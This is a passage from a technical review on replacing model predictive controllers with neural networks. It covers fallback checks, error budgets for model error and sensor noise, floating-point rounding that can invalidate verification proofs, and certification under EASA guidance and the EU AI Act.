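The network removes most of the extra cost caused by a poor first plan but hardly helps when the first plan is good. On the robot arm, it makes the result from a good first plan slightly worse even though the controller applies about 97% of its proposals, so a low fallback rate is not evidence that the network is useful.

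The network also saves much less time here than in the earlier experiments, because the MPC solver is faster. A complete decision takes 0.32 to 0.46 ms, while the solver averages 12 to 35 ms, so the network is 27 to 92 times faster. For a system with strict deadlines, predictable timing may matter more than this speed-up. On the arm, the solver's time has a standard deviation of 270 ms, compared with 0.012 ms for the network and check. Using only the stored plan takes about 0.1 ms.

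Without the check, networks trained to imitate the MPC never reached the target on the robot arm, while the Sequential-AMPC network trained by simulation reached it in 91.3% of runs on average. All the training examples started with the arm at rest, so the imitating networks had no examples of how to plan from a moving state.

These checks need a known plant model and a backup law. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) proposes a check for plants that engineers can simulate but can't describe with equations. The controller simulates an action and accepts it only if a planner finds further actions that lead back to the previous state. Otherwise it tries another action. The check would reject a safe action if the planner missed an existing way back or if the plant couldn't return within the planning horizon.

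The guarantee for stored plans also assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the model. If a disturbance moves the state away from the model's prediction, both the new proposal and the stored plan may be unsafe. In that case, Clement and colleagues' program tries once to solve the MPC problem and records a failure if it can't. Their main tests used the same model for the plant and the check, and the program never had to take this step.

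## Model error, hardware and certification in robots and infrastructure

A stored safe plan protects the loop only if the plant behaves like its model, and the other guarantees depend on similar assumptions. Most of the proofs assume that the plant follows known equations, the controller reads the state exactly and without delay, and the network computes without rounding. Every difference between these assumptions and the installed machine reduces the reference loop's margin.

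### One margin for every error

In the small example, the reference law turns the plant into x⁺ = 0.5x, so the loop tolerates a total error of 0.5 per step before |x| can exceed 1. The earlier calculations let the network use all of it. Now suppose that the plant multiplies the state by 1.2 + d instead of 1.2, that the controller reads x + n instead of x, and that an outside disturbance adds w. If the network's error at that reading is e, the loop becomes

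x⁺ = 0.5x + d·x − 0.7n + e + w.

Delay is part of n, because an old reading differs from the current state by however far the state has moved since. In the worst case, all the errors push the state in the same direction, so their largest effects add up:

| Source of error | Assumed size | Largest effect on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.100 |
| Outside disturbance | up to 0.05 per step | 0.050 |
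| Sensor noise | up to 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Delay | state moves up to 0.1 before the input acts | 0.070 |
| Rounding in the network | up to 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Left for the approximation error | | 0.240 |

When the whole margin was available for the network's error, four samples and a slope limit of 1 were enough, because they certify an error bound of 0.435. To certify a bound of 0.24, the engineers need nine samples. The samples must also extend beyond the permitted range, because the controller can receive a measurement of 1.15 when the state is 1.

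A stricter specification leaves much less room for error in the network. Suppose the state also has to settle within 0.5 of zero. If the plant multiplies the state by 1.3, the loop multiplies it by 0.6, and the other errors, including the network's, may total only 0.2. Noise, delay, rounding and the disturbance take up 0.16. That leaves 0.04 for the network's error, and certifying that bound takes 66 samples.

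Some errors are impossible for any network to compensate for. For example, if the first input arrives a full step late, a plant that starts at x = 1 reaches 1.2 before the controller has any effect.

The same sharing affects the drone that Alsmeier and colleagues simulated, where a thrust error of 3 N tightened the constraints by about 9.4. If an unmodelled force of up to 2 N also acted on the drone, the tightening would rise to 15.6 by their formula. This would lower the highest permitted altitude from 40 m to 24.4 m and rule out the target of 25 m. Getting back to 9.4 would require reducing the network's share from 3 N to 1 N. That would take about four times as much training data, even if the engineers also cut the error at the samples from 2 N to 0.5 N.

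It therefore makes sense to estimate the other errors before generating the data, as Nubert and colleagues did for model error on their robot arm.

### Bounding the error of the plant model

Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to include model error in a proof, as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. A bounded disturbance fits directly into the budget, but someone has to establish the bound.

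Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, do this by comparing a simple model with a detailed physics simulator:

1. Choose a grid of states and inputs. From each combination, run both the model and the simulator for one step.
2. Train a small network whose output is at least as large as the difference between the two results at every grid point.
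3. Add an allowance for the gaps between grid points, based on Lipschitz constants, as in the covering bound.
4. Treat the total as the size of a disturbance, and build a controller that tolerates it.

The bound can vary with the state and input, so the controller doesn't have to assume the largest error everywhere.

One of their two test cases is a wheeled robot that can drive in any direction within a 3-by-3 area. It receives a command every 0.3 seconds, and each command can move it up to 0.3 units along each axis. At the grid points, the trained bound is at most 0.11 along one axis and 0.08 along the other. With the constants they report, their formula adds about 0.2 to cover the gaps between grid points, mostly because they let the bounding network have a slope of up to 10. The guaranteed bound is therefore between about 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Where it is near 0.3, the controller can't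 guarantee that the robot moves forward at all.

A finer grid or a lower slope limit would tighten the bound, but collecting the data and solving the optimisation already took about a day and a half for two state variables and two inputs. As with the MPC law, the Lipschitz constants of the difference between the model and the simulator are estimates because they come from finite data. The method bounds only this difference, so engineers still need a separate allowance for the difference between the simulator and the real robot.

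### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A network with a single ReLU shows what this can do to a proof. Let its output be

u = max(0, 32,000,000 − 0.7x) − 32,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, this equals −0.7x for every permitted state, so the network matches the reference law exactly. But in 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 32 million are 2 apart, so the ReLU's output always rounds to 32,000,000 and u is always zero. The plant then runs without control and soon exceeds its limit. In 64-bit arithmetic the error is less than 0.00000001, so tests on a desktop computer using that precision would not reveal the problem.

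*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) used large numbers in a similar way to defeat a formally verified program. The program certifies that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a given one. Its own calculations are exact, but it assumes the classifier's are too.

For three ordinary classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. A search at the distances normally used for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, found none.

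Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, however, the classifier gave a different label to an image within the certified distance. After similar changes to the other two classifiers, the search found counterexamples to 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

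Murray didn't test controllers, but a ReLU controller does the same kind of arithmetic. In an ordinary network the rounding errors are usually tiny, and an allowance like the 0.005 in the budget would be more than enough. But a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't show whether a network is ordinary or like the example above, so engineers have to bound the rounding error separately.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't account for rounding. Two almost identical states can fall on either side of a rounding threshold, so their outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the states are. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a bound on the largest rounding error, ρ. Applied to the covering bound, this gives

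‖error‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_ref + L_NN)·δ + 2ρ,

if the engineers measure ε_D on the deployed network. One ρ covers rounding at the sample, and the other covers rounding at the state in question.

Calculating L_NN also requires care because it uses spectral norms, which a computer can only approximate. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the true norm from below, so it can give an unsafe underestimate. Murray uses a method that approaches the norm from above and accounts for rounding errors.

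The complete check takes milliseconds per image. Accounting for rounding eliminated few certificates on most of the classifiers tested. An older tool, GPUPoly, lost most of its certificates on most of these classifiers when it accounted for 32-bit rounding.

### Different hardware and compressed weights

The same calculation can give different results on different hardware, even in the same number format, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so if it rounds down, adding from left to right gives 0. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Processors that do many additions in parallel may also change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different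 outputs for the same input.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the deployed one. They demonstrate this with networks that detect the number format or the order of additions and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the team tested gave wrong results for these networks. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it would still analyse the exact network.

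These networks were deliberately malicious, so engineers who train their own are unlikely to produce one by accident. Someone who buys a trained network for a power station has more reason to worry. In either case, the safest course is to fix the number format, the order of operations and the processor, and then verify that program. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert's proofs for their car and aircraft networks already allow for rounding.

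Compressing the weights can cause larger errors than rounding during the calculation. Suppose an output neuron adds up 64 inputs, with all inputs and weights between −1 and 1. Storing each weight in 8 bits changes it by up to 0.004, so the output can change by up to 0.25, which is more than the 0.24 left for the network in the budget. The errors usually cancel in part, giving a typical total of about 0.02, but a proof must cover the worst case. The compressed weights are known before deployment, so engineers can verify the network with those weights instead of the originals.

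### Evidence from infrastructure and robots

The infrastructure cases rely mostly on models and simulation, while the two robotic cases also include hardware tests:

| Application | Evidence for the network or approximation | Did the original have a guarantee to pass on? |
|---|---|---|
| Power converter (Schwan and colleagues) | computed stability proof for a mathematical model | yes, stability |
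| Chemical reactor (Alsmeier and colleagues) | proof that relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant, plus simulation | yes, safety and stability |
| Power grid screening (Manoharan) | simulation on three test grids | no, the original calculates overloads and doesn't control the grid |
| Robot arm (Nubert and colleagues) | hardware test, but too many failures for a statistical guarantee | yes, for a limited disturbance |
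| Impact wrench (Benazet and colleagues) | hardware test and a statistical guarantee of close imitation | no, the MPC may exceed its state limits |

None of the five has all three of a formally guaranteed original controller, a proof that covers the network, and a hardware test. The power converter has the strongest proof, but a converter's component values change with temperature and age. Anyone installing such a network would need to check that the proof holds across the full range of those values, or reserve part of the margin for the changes.

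Both hardware tests revealed problems that comparing the network with the MPC in simulation could not have shown. The arm's measurements were noisy, and the wrench differed slightly from its model. In the grid case, the operating conditions changed. Training the network to imitate the original controller more closely would not have solved any of these problems.

### What aviation authorities ask for

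An approval applies to a particular design and rests on evidence about that design. If the evidence concerns a table or an optimiser, it doesn't cover a network whose output depends on the weights produced by a training run. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of a learned model can't be separated from its data and learning process. Its requirements for AI assurance include:

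- evidence that the system does its job safely and reliably throughout a declared operating domain
- robustness tests and checks of abnormal and extreme conditions
- controls on the selection, labelling and quality of the training data
- control over which version is in use, and monitoring after deployment

A replacement network should operate only within the region where the error bound holds. Its training labels are the original controller's outputs, so a poor solution from the solver creates a labelling error. Retraining the network or moving it to another processor creates a new version that needs its own evidence.

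EASA's detailed guidance calls for *learning assurance*, which Christensen and colleagues say extends the usual development process for aircraft software with separate stages for training the model and verifying it. Applicants must give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises, verify the network against formal requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operating domain. Christensen and colleagues add that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a very large input space. Applicants would therefore need evidence beyond a test like the one for the impact wrench.

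Much of the European framework for AI in aviation is still in draft. EASA published the current guidance, Issue 2 of its concept paper, in March 2024. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) describes plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

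The November proposal deals with AI that assists people or works with them. A network that flies an aircraft with little or no human intervention belongs to a higher level, which EASA calls advanced automation. EASA (2026) covers this level and reinforcement learning in a proposed third issue of the concept paper. Consultation on the third issue closed on 12 August 2026.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, is drafting the industry's own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States (AS6983 in older papers). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Three supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

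### Using the original as the specification

Engineers normally verify aircraft software by breaking a high-level requirement into smaller ones and checking each. This is difficult for a learned system, because nobody can write down what it should do for every input. A replacement network is an exception, since the original controller already gives the required output for each input.

Christensen and colleagues use this to argue that their Safety Nets, which override a network wherever it disagrees with the original table, meet three of EASA's objectives. Two of them, LM-10 and IMP-11, call for verification against requirements. If the table is the requirement, checking every grid point verifies the Safety Net completely. The third, LM-04, requires a bound on the generalisation error, which here is zero. The argument works for any network, because one that disagrees with the table more often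 only needs more overrides.

This is the researchers' argument, and EASA has not yet ruled on it. The zero error also applies only at grid points, so states between them still need rounding or a separate check.

Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each subsystem. At 1.58 µs per query, the speed Boniol and colleagues measured for the older ACAS Xu networks on a desktop computer, checking that many states would take about half an hour. The check is therefore manageable, although storing the exceptions could take a lot of memory.

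An MPC has no finite list of states to check. The requirement could instead be that the network's output stays within ε of the MPC's throughout a region, which a covering bound or an MILP can establish. The safety case then has to show, first, that the MPC loop is safe despite errors of up to ε and, second, that the network meets this limit. If the engineers retrain the network, they have to redo only the second part, as long as the plant, the limit and the region stay the same.

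The original controller still needs validation before it can serve as a specification, because an exact copy repeats any faults it has. For example, a network that exactly reproduced the ACAS Xu table would also reproduce the table's faults.

### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these include safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the page's examples is an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

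The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation generally don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A network that decides when a district heating company should fill its hot water store to save money probably isn't a safety component if separate equipment keeps temperatures and pressures safe. A network that replaces the MPC controlling the pressure in a gas pipeline probably is, even if the operator installed it only to save computing time. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the infrastructure category as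 narrow because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

The amendment also postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards companies use to work out how to comply are late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

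Robots and aircraft come mainly under their own laws. The amendment moves AI in machinery to the EU's machinery regulation, where the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

Replacing a controller with a network can add requirements that did not apply to the original. For instance, if a high-risk system uses a trained model, the model's training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria. For a network trained on MPC solutions, engineers would probably have to show that the samples cover the states the plant can reach and that the solver's answers are correct.

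AI systems already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new certification unless their design changes significantly after that date, and further units of the same model can still be sold. After such a change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements. If the original controller counts as a high-risk AI system, replacing it with a neural network would probably be a significant change, however closely the network matches the controller.
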